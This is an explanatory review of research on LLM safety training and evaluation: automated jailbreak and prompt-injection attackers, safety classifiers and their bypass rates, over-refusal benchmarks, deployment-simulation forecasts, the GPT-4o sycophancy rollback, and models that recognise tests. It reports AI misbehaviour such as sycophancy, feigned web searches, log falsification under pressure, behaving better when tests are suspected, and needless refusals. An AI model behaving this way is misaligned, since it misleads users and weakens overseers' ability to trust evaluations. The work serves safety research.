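Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested whether the source of the training attacks matters. They trained one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that another, Llama 3.1 8B, would answer them. The attacking model saw no examples of known jailbreaks and learned only from this reward:

reward = bypass × intent

Bypass is 0 if the target refuses. Otherwise, it rises toward 1 as the answer becomes more specific and convincing. Intent, also between 0 and 1, measures how fully the answer serves the original request. Multiplying the two keeps the attacker from earning reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one.

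The researchers then trained Llama on about 800 successful rewrites and about 800 plain harmful requests. Reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to only 48%, so they fine-tuned it on its own best refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then tested it against five published attack methods left out of training, scoring each response from 0 to 1 for how much convincing, specific harmful help it gave. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%.

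For comparison, they repeated the training with attacks from just one of the five published methods, which repeatedly revises a request in response to the target's replies. The average fell by only 28.6%, even though the test included that method. The model became much harder to attack with that method but improved less against most of the others.

This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks affects how well refusal carries over to other attacks. But the researchers compared their attacker with only one known method, on one small model, and a mixture of known methods might have worked as well. The transfer was also uneven. Harmful help fell by 46% to 75% for three of the attack methods, but by only 20% to 28% for the one that adapts to the target's replies. Translating requests into less widely spoken languages became more effective on one of the two test sets, though its score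 was still low (0.115).

Safety classifiers can depend just as much on familiar attacks. These separate models label requests as safe or harmful so that a chatbot's operator can block the harmful ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and 9.9 for Llama Guard 3 1B, but those two classified only about half of the new prompts correctly and misjudged more than a third of the harmless prompts in the full test.

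The drops in accuracy are hard to compare because the two sets contained different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything will therefore score much worse on the new set, even if it detects harmful prompts equally well in both. Llama Guard 3 8B, for instance, lost 26 points of accuracy, but Young's figures imply that it caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall sharply, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

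That drop may mean that Qwen3Guard was trained on some of the public prompts or had learned their style. The new prompts were also less clear-cut, since they presented harmful aims as business or research. One example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, which many people would want a chatbot to answer.

### Training on plausible conversations

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, produces jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. It takes a user conversation, such as one about debugging software, and tries to steer it toward forbidden help in one message or over several. A grader scores how close the defending model's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, and that score determines both models' rewards.

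OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. This filtering should keep the training prompts closer to what people actually send, so the defender can't rely on strange formatting to recognize an attack. But it also makes the harmful examples look more like harmless ones, which presumably raises the risk of over-refusal unless the training includes similar harmless conversations.

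OpenAI's reported gains for GPT-5.6 are in resisting prompt injection. The company trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on several datasets and an entire area of use, agentic coding, that it had excluded from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in one. In another test, GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them on the model, and fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, though the two models differ in ways other than this training.

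These results show that training against a strong attacker can carry over to new attacks and settings. They are weaker evidence about refusals, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and OpenAI reports no similar gains on jailbreaks. OpenAI says it measured over-refusal but gives no figures.

### When the user's intent is unclear

Many requests are hard to judge even though they contain no trick. A question about how a poison affects the body could come from a nursing student or a poisoner. Researchers call such information dual-use because it has both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that teaching a model when to refuse works for openly malicious requests but is brittle for dual-use ones.

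In one example, two requests asked for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with more suspicious wording. The model responded to what the wording suggested about the user, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

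reward = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows. Mistakes should also harm users less, since a model that wrongly treats the nursing student as suspicious can still explain the basics.

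Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. An automated grader labeled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

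Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful on 53% of prompts and the refusal-trained model more helpful on 30%.

Because the comparison was controlled, it is strong evidence that the kind of safety training matters when intent is unclear. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts does not necessarily mean that the model gave users more of what they asked for, because the scale gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 2 points to a refusal that adds safety information. The prompts came from real use, but OpenAI selected those on safety-related topics, so they do not reflect the natural mix of requests.

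### Harmless requests in tests and in live use

The over-refusal rate of the model from the CHASE experiment depended heavily on the test. The model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful requests. Of the XSTest prompts, it answered 76% of those asking for definitions, 24% of those with figurative language, and 8% of those set in a safe context such as a game or story.

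Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern by pointing out that most jailbreaks involve pretending or role-play, but most role-play requests may still be harmless. If one in a hundred were an attack, refusing them all would block 99 harmless requests for every attack. Even with these refusals, a set of handwritten role-play jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time.

The perfect score on ordinary instructions is limited evidence about other everyday requests, because those instructions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. On MT-Bench, a broader test of conversation, the model's score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in reasoning-heavy categories. The training may therefore affect everyday users mostly by making answers worse, which a count of refusals would miss.

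Anthropic has published refusal rates from live traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training examples from written rules about what to block and what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. They translated and paraphrased these examples, applied jailbreak techniques to them, and added a pool of harmless queries.

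With classifiers for chemical weapons, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on live Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. An early prototype that put more weight on resisting attacks refused far more often. The researchers consider the rules about permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal.

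*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. In a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

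| System | Prompts | Refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CHASE model | 100 ordinary instructions | 0% |
| CHASE model | 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | 55.6% |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Live Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 points more than without them |
| Successor | Live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That probably overstates how much the method improved. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the first system, it refused 0.073% of live queries, so the successor's rate was about a third lower. Two intermediate versions refused even fewer, at 0.038% and 0.036%. They seemed easier to break, but testers found so few successful attacks on any of the three newer systems that the difference could be due to chance. The 0.05% also includes any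 harmful queries that the system correctly flagged, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be even lower.

The XSTest figure, like Gemini's refusals of harmless requests after consistency training, is a poor guide to how often real users are refused. If one message in a thousand resembled an XSTest prompt and the CHASE model answered all the others, it would refuse about 0.056% of messages, close to the rate for Anthropic's successor.

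Even when the average flag rate is low, some users can be flagged much more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. If 1% of queries were about chemistry or biology and accounted for all the flags, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those queries were flagged. A benchmark like XSTest helps identify which users are affected, and live traffic shows how many.

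The low rates also depend on how the developer sets up the classifier. A classifier can produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. For the first two systems in their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Qwen3Guard, which Young tested with its default settings, misjudged about 9% of harmless prompts, most of them ordinary conversations. Refusal training has no equally simple control. Refusal training also usually covers many subjects, so a low refusal rate for a weapons classifier does not show that a broader fix would cause as few mistakes.

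### What the resilience gap leaves out

Developers who compare models by their resistance to jailbreaks can miss these costs completely. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use a measure called the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate under attack

The benchmark sends a model 264 hazardous requests, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Across eight open models, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the requests were disguised. For requests about violent crimes, it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a model can refuse nearly all plain requests on a subject and still answer many disguised ones.

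The resilience gap does not measure over-refusal because every request in the benchmark is hazardous and every clear refusal counts as safe. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both plain and disguised requests and have a gap of zero. A model that responds safely to 90% of plain requests and 80% of disguised ones has a gap of 10 points. If its developer trained it to reject anything that looks like role-play, its safe-response rate on disguised requests might rise to 97%. The gap would then be −7 points, which would look like excellent resistance even if the model had also started refusing legitimate requests from novelists.

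Three of the eight models had negative gaps. Maple and colleagues list possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, errors by the automated judge, and refusal based on the features of the jailbreak. They warn that a developer could raise a model's score by training it to reject jailbreak-like prompts even when they are harmless, and note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." They recommend also checking capability scores, which would identify a model that does nothing, but a model that refuses only harmless role-play might still score well. A developer could test for this by putting harmless requests into the same disguises and counting how many the model answers.

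## Do scores on adversarial prompts predict behavior in real use?

Testing a model on harmless requests in jailbreak formats can show a fix's side effects, but it can't show whether the original fault has become rarer in ordinary conversation. Developers often judge that reduction from scores on adversarial prompts. OpenAI has checked how well such scores predict a model's behavior after release and compared them with forecasts based on ordinary conversations.

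### Replaying ordinary conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made these forecasts by deployment simulation. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was in use, the same grader checked its replies to real users.

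The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The 20 categories include forbidden content, such as harassment and help with violent crime, and several kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Two categories, encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot and reinforcing delusional beliefs, are close to sycophancy, which has no category of its own. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for the other models in retrospect.

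For comparison, they used Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. Both methods use messages from real users, and the main difference is that OpenAI selected prompts from conversations in which its models had misbehaved. OpenAI does not claim that the scores match real rates, but a developer could still hope that when a score improves, the real rate improves too.

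### Predicting the direction of change

The study has both kinds of forecast for nine categories across three changes from one model to the next, which gives 27 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted in 20 cases whether the real rate would rise or fall, and the challenging prompts did so in 16. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

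The 54% is about what a coin toss would get, partly because the researchers counted ties as wrong predictions. Three of the six misses were ties on the extremism prompts, where every model had a perfect score. Without these three cases, the challenging prompts gave the right prediction in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9 of 10. The real rates for extremism were also tiny, between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so chance may have affected them. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results for all 27 cases are a better guide to what a developer can expect.

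In the other three misses, the score moved in the wrong direction. The table shows them, along with one correct prediction.

| Models compared | Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |
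| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |

The sexual content result is the most worrying for a developer who relies on such scores, because failures fell by 41% on the challenging prompts but rose by 67% in real use. The simulation also predicted a fall, so the selection of difficult prompts can't be the whole explanation. For hate, failures did fall as predicted, but by less in real use (53%) than on the challenging prompts (87%).

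These comparisons all involve whole models, which differ in far more than one fix. Their users may also have asked for different things. Even if a fix for sexual content worked perfectly, the rate in real use could still rise if other changes made the new model more permissive. The study therefore shows how well a score forecasts the next model's behavior, but not how much of any improvement came from training on adversarial prompts.

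### Predicting the rates themselves

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation's predicted rates with the actual rates. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a fault's actual rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. Any forecast that roughly gets this order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

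The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, but overall it did not. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. So the simulation is useful for spotting large changes, but it tends to add error when a rate is stable.

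It did better against rate estimates based on the challenging prompts, outperforming them in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But after seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made those estimates look worse than they were, so they don't treat the corrected result as confirmation.

The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled. The researchers mostly blame differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

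The forecast for emotional reliance is more relevant to sycophancy. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000, but the real rate rose to 32.1, from 12.6 with GPT-5.2. An older model wrote the earlier replies in each simulated conversation, so the method can't show how a long exchange with the new model would develop. That limitation may not explain the underestimate, because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

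Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to set its classifier thresholds. These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with older models. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time. They may also be less accurate for other companies' models, because all WildChat conversations are with ChatGPT.

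### Good test results before a bad release

A model can also score well when nobody has tested for a fault that users will encounter. On April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew for sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions.

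OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Offline tests, including those on behavior, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The problem was clear by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

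None of the tests that OpenAI required before release tracked sycophancy. The episode shows that a model can do well on many other tests and still have a serious fault that people notice within days. It doesn't show that a good sycophancy score fails to predict real behavior, because there was no such score.

The A/B test is the more surprising failure, because it used real users' ordinary conversations. But it recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, all of which can favor a flattering model. The update had also added a training reward based on those same ratings, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on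 short-term feedback.

A later A/B test, of GPT-5, used a sycophancy grader instead of relying on what users liked. Testing on ordinary conversations is useful only if someone looks for the right fault. Deployment simulation includes an automated search for new kinds of misbehavior, which would have found calculator hacking before release. It is less clear whether the search would detect a gradual shift toward flattery, because each reply might look normal on its own.

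### Models that recognize tests

Scores can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test in real conversations and in tests of coding, mathematics and misbehavior. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Two monitors read the model's reasoning. One looked for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), and the other looked for any reasoning about how people would grade or oversee it.

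| Sign of awareness | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges it to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |
| The model mentions an alignment test | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

Simulated deployments had rates much closer to those in real conversations, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. The copy of the model often identified tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork and users trying out the model.

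The first row measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and the other rows measure whether it considers the possibility unprompted. A model that answers correctly when asked may not have considered it beforehand. The challenging prompts come from real conversations and should look much less like tests, so their poor prediction of real behavior is more likely due to selection than to evaluation awareness. A synthetic test can have both problems.

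### How training can teach a model to recognize tests

A model trained on honeypots may learn to behave well only when a scenario looks staged. If the developer uses the same program to write the training scenarios and the test, that model will still pass.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* similarly warns that training on honeypots, or on prompts that superficially resemble them, might make a model more aware of evaluation, for instance if both come from the same process and it differs from real use. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* concludes that developers who test with synthetic honeypots should not also train on them.

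But removing such prompts may not be enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 often mentioned being tested even though Anthropic left them out of its training. Anthropic suspects it encouraged this by training the model to think more carefully about the motives behind users' prompts. A model that considers why someone would send a strange request will sometimes conclude that the request is a test.

Training for other skills can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looked at a stage of o3's training that rewarded ability and contained no alignment scenarios. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about how a task is scored can help a model earn reward on many kinds of task, so training may encourage it even when nobody intends it to.

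Models have some ability to tell tests from real conversations even before post-training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activity of six open models. In each, they found a pattern that distinguished prompts in which the model was told it was talking to a real user from prompts in which it was told it was talking to an evaluator. They then used the pattern to separate WildChat messages from benchmark questions. At the best layer of every model, a randomly chosen benchmark question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen real message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

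Two of the models, both from the Olmo 3 family, have public versions from each stage of training. The pattern already worked in the base models, worked better after supervised fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same. Benchmark questions differ from chat messages in subject and style, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences.

A grader found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which responses would mention it. A developer who searches only a model's written reasoning could therefore miss much of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a more recent model, has significant evaluation awareness that it does not always put into words.

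Evaluation awareness matters for a fix only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5 and reran its tests. Suppressing several of these patterns made the model more sycophantic, meaning it pushed back less clearly against users who were convinced of something impossible. But suppressing random patterns sometimes changed the scores as much, so Anthropic thinks awareness is unlikely to have a severe effect on its sycophancy test.

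A similar experiment moderately increased misbehavior in Sonnet 4.5, which did train on honeypots. In Opus 4.5, the increase was slight and appeared in only a few settings. This difference fits the idea that honeypot training makes good behavior depend more on recognizing a test, though the two experiments used somewhat different patterns and tests.

Further training may hide the problem without solving it. One of OpenAI's tests pressures a model to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's ability training and its release, the share of responses on this test with misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or just learned to stop writing this reasoning down.

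### Testing one model with and without the fix

To measure transfer, a developer needs to train two versions of a model in the same way, except that one receives the examples meant to fix the fault and the other receives an equal amount of ordinary data. The developer then tests both versions on four sets of prompts.

The first set contains new prompts in the style of the training data, to check that the fix worked at all. The second applies a kind of pressure that the training did not include, ideally written by a different author or program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar practice for jailbreaks, in which half the prompts in the company's fixed tests came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. The third is ordinary traffic in its natural proportions. The last contains harmless prompts that resemble the adversarial ones but make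 the discouraged behavior correct, such as one where a user points out a real mistake.

The table below shows results for an invented sycophancy fix. The final column gives about how many conversations with each version the developer needs to detect the difference reliably.

| Test | Sycophantic without the fix | Sycophantic with the fix | Relative reduction | Share of the trained effect | Conversations needed per version |
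|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts in the training style | 40% | 4% | 90% | 1 | 17 |
| Held-out pressure | 30% | 18% | 40% | 0.44 | 195 |
| Ordinary traffic | 2% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.22 | 17,300 |

The share of the trained effect is a simple measure of transfer:

share = relative reduction on the new kind of prompt ÷ relative reduction on prompts in the training style

This is 40% ÷ 90%, or 0.44, for held-out pressure and 20% ÷ 90%, or 0.22, for ordinary traffic. Four fifths of the sycophancy remains in ordinary use, though someone who saw only the first row would think the fix had nearly eliminated it.

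Relative reductions make the rows comparable. The fix lowered sycophancy by 36 percentage points on the training-style prompts and by 0.4 points in ordinary traffic, where the largest possible drop was 2 points. The absolute numbers still matter to users, since this fix would prevent about 4,000 sycophantic conversations in every million ordinary ones.

Grading errors can distort the ratio, especially when the fault is rare. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations with each version, the true rates are about 1% and 0.6%, a reduction of 40%, and the ratio is 0.44 instead of 0.22. Developers should check a sample of the flagged conversations by hand before concluding that a fix transfers poorly.

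Counting errors on the harmless look-alikes can change whether the fix is a net improvement. Suppose 3% of ordinary conversations contain a valid correction, and the model accepts 95% of those corrections without the fix but 80% with it. In 10,000 conversations, the fix prevents 40 cases of sycophancy, but it also makes the model wrongly reject 45 more of the 300 valid corrections. The fix would cause slightly more failures than it prevents, although every row of the table shows an improvement.

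The developer should also test both versions over the same period. Williams and colleagues found that a single released model's rates of misbehavior typically varied more over time than rates differed between models. System prompt updates and other adjustments may account for some of this. A developer who compares one month with the next could easily credit a fix with a change that would have happened anyway. Replaying the same conversation openings with both versions avoids this problem, and reduces random variation if the two versions tend to fail on the same openings.

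### Detecting a rare fault

The number of conversations needed grows quickly as a fault becomes rarer. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the fix, a standard approximation for the number needed with each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, counting errors in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

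Suppose a fix halves the rate of a fault, from 0.10% of conversations to 0.05%. The squared term is 7.84, the bracket is about 0.0015, and the squared difference is 0.00000025, so the developer would need about 47,000 conversations with each version. The fault would appear in about 47 conversations without the fix and 24 with it. If the fix reduced the rate by only a fifth, to 0.08%, the developer would need about 350,000 conversations with each version.

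OpenAI can do this, since it had about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for the simulation study. A university group that replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations could detect the halving but probably not the smaller reduction. OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to work for faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Even tens of thousands of ordinary conversations may not show whether a fix benefits users, though a few dozen adversarial prompts can show that it works on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

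### How much sycophancy follows pushback?

Most of the sycophancy in Claude's guidance conversations came without pushback, and Anthropic's figures make it possible to estimate how much. Relationships made up 12% of these conversations. With the pushback rates that Anthropic found for relationships (21%) and for other areas (15%), the overall share of conversations with pushback is about:

0.12 × 21% + 0.88 × 15% = 15.7%

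Out of 1,000 guidance conversations, about 157 would contain pushback and 843 would not. Claude is sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, so about 28 of the first group and 76 of the second would be sycophantic. Roughly three quarters of these 104 sycophantic conversations would contain no pushback.

Anthropic's published sycophancy rates don't quite match. Rates of 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without would give an overall rate of 10.4%, but Anthropic reports 9%, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. If the overall rate and the rate with pushback are both right, the rate without pushback would be about 7.3%, and 69% of the sycophantic conversations would contain no pushback, which leaves the conclusion much the same.

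Suppose a fix lowers Claude's rate of sycophancy in conversations with pushback to 9%, the same as in conversations without it. A test made up of conversations with pushback would show a 50% reduction. Across all guidance conversations, sycophancy would fall by about 14%, from about 104 per 1,000 conversations to 90.

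## Which training data make a fix general?

A fix that works only against pushback leaves most sycophancy in place, so developers need training data that produce a broader fix. Before chat assistants existed, researchers studied the similar question of whether a model learns more from examples written to fool it than from examples written normally.

### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran the best-controlled test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Their models read a short passage and marked the words that answered a question. To get training questions, the researchers showed crowdworkers the opening lines of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each. They randomly assigned 741 workers to fool a model called BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. Everyone earned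 75 cents per passage, and workers trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each success. Because workers were assigned at random, differences between the sets of questions come from the task, not the people who did it.

Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, but the researchers trained models on three smaller sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched by passage. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage in that set, the second set had the same number of questions, drawn at random from everything the BERT group had written about the passage, and the third had the same number from the workers who had no model.

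The table shows the average share of answers that a third model, RoBERTa, got exactly right. The adversarial tests came from earlier research. The 12 outside tests covered subjects such as biomedicine, news and trivia.

| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Random sample from the workers trying to fool BERT | 33.5% | 42.6% |
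| Questions written normally | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| 23,100 existing questions | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Existing questions and those that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Existing questions and the random sample | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Existing questions and those written normally | 28.7% | 47.7% |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores on other adversarial questions by eight or nine points but lowered scores on the outside tests. The loss was larger for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of the 12 outside tests when trained on normal questions instead, by more than ten points on six of them.

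Most of RoBERTa's loss came from keeping only the successful attacks. When trained on the random sample, which included failed attempts, RoBERTa did just as well on the adversarial tests and scored almost five points higher on the outside ones. Adding only successful attacks to the existing questions made it worse on the outside tests than adding nothing. Developers often select red-team data this way, as Irpan and colleagues did when they kept only the jailbreaks that had worked.

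The kinds of questions workers wrote may explain this. Of the 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the normal ones. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid asking for them. In random samples of 100, 18 adversarial questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 normal ones. RoBERTa accordingly gained about ten points on DROP, an outside test that is also adversarial, and lost about ten on questions about news.

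These question-answering results apply only partly to chatbot behavior. The models learned the task largely from the training questions, whereas a chatbot can already hold a conversation before anyone tries to fix it. Fixing a chatbot may therefore do less damage elsewhere. Each question also had one right answer, so the study couldn't measure coldness or stubbornness. But the selection bias probably applies to chatbots too, since anyone who searches for failures will leave out what the model already does well.

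*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), a study of offensive language, is closer to the behavior of chatbots. It collected 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 standard examples for training a detector. None of the offensive adversarial examples analyzed from the first round contained profanity, while 23% contained negation. The workers who wrote them had apparently found that the detector caught swearing. A detector trained only on these messages might stop catching it, but the researchers also trained on an existing collection of toxic comments.

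### Twenty rounds of attacks

Kaushik and colleagues collected attacks against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, retrained the model after each of 20 rounds and had workers attack the updated version. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. For comparison, some other workers attacked a model that stayed the same, and others wrote statements without a model.

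The test was about 1,000 statements that experts had written with no model involved. Normal data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then stopped helping much. By the end, the model trained on attacks against its own updated versions was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on normal data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. Training on attacks against the unchanged model gave a result in between.

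Retraining helped because workers had to keep finding new weaknesses. Their statements became more complex and varied, and contained fewer accidental clues to the answer. This supports attacking a model again after each fix, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-Red against defenders that were also learning.

But training and testing used the same ten paragraphs. On two outside datasets, all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy as no extra training. Many rounds of attacks can evidently cover a subject better than normal examples do, but the study found no evidence that the benefit spreads to other subjects. The adversarial examples also cost about twice as much to collect.

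### Advising someone else about a dilemma

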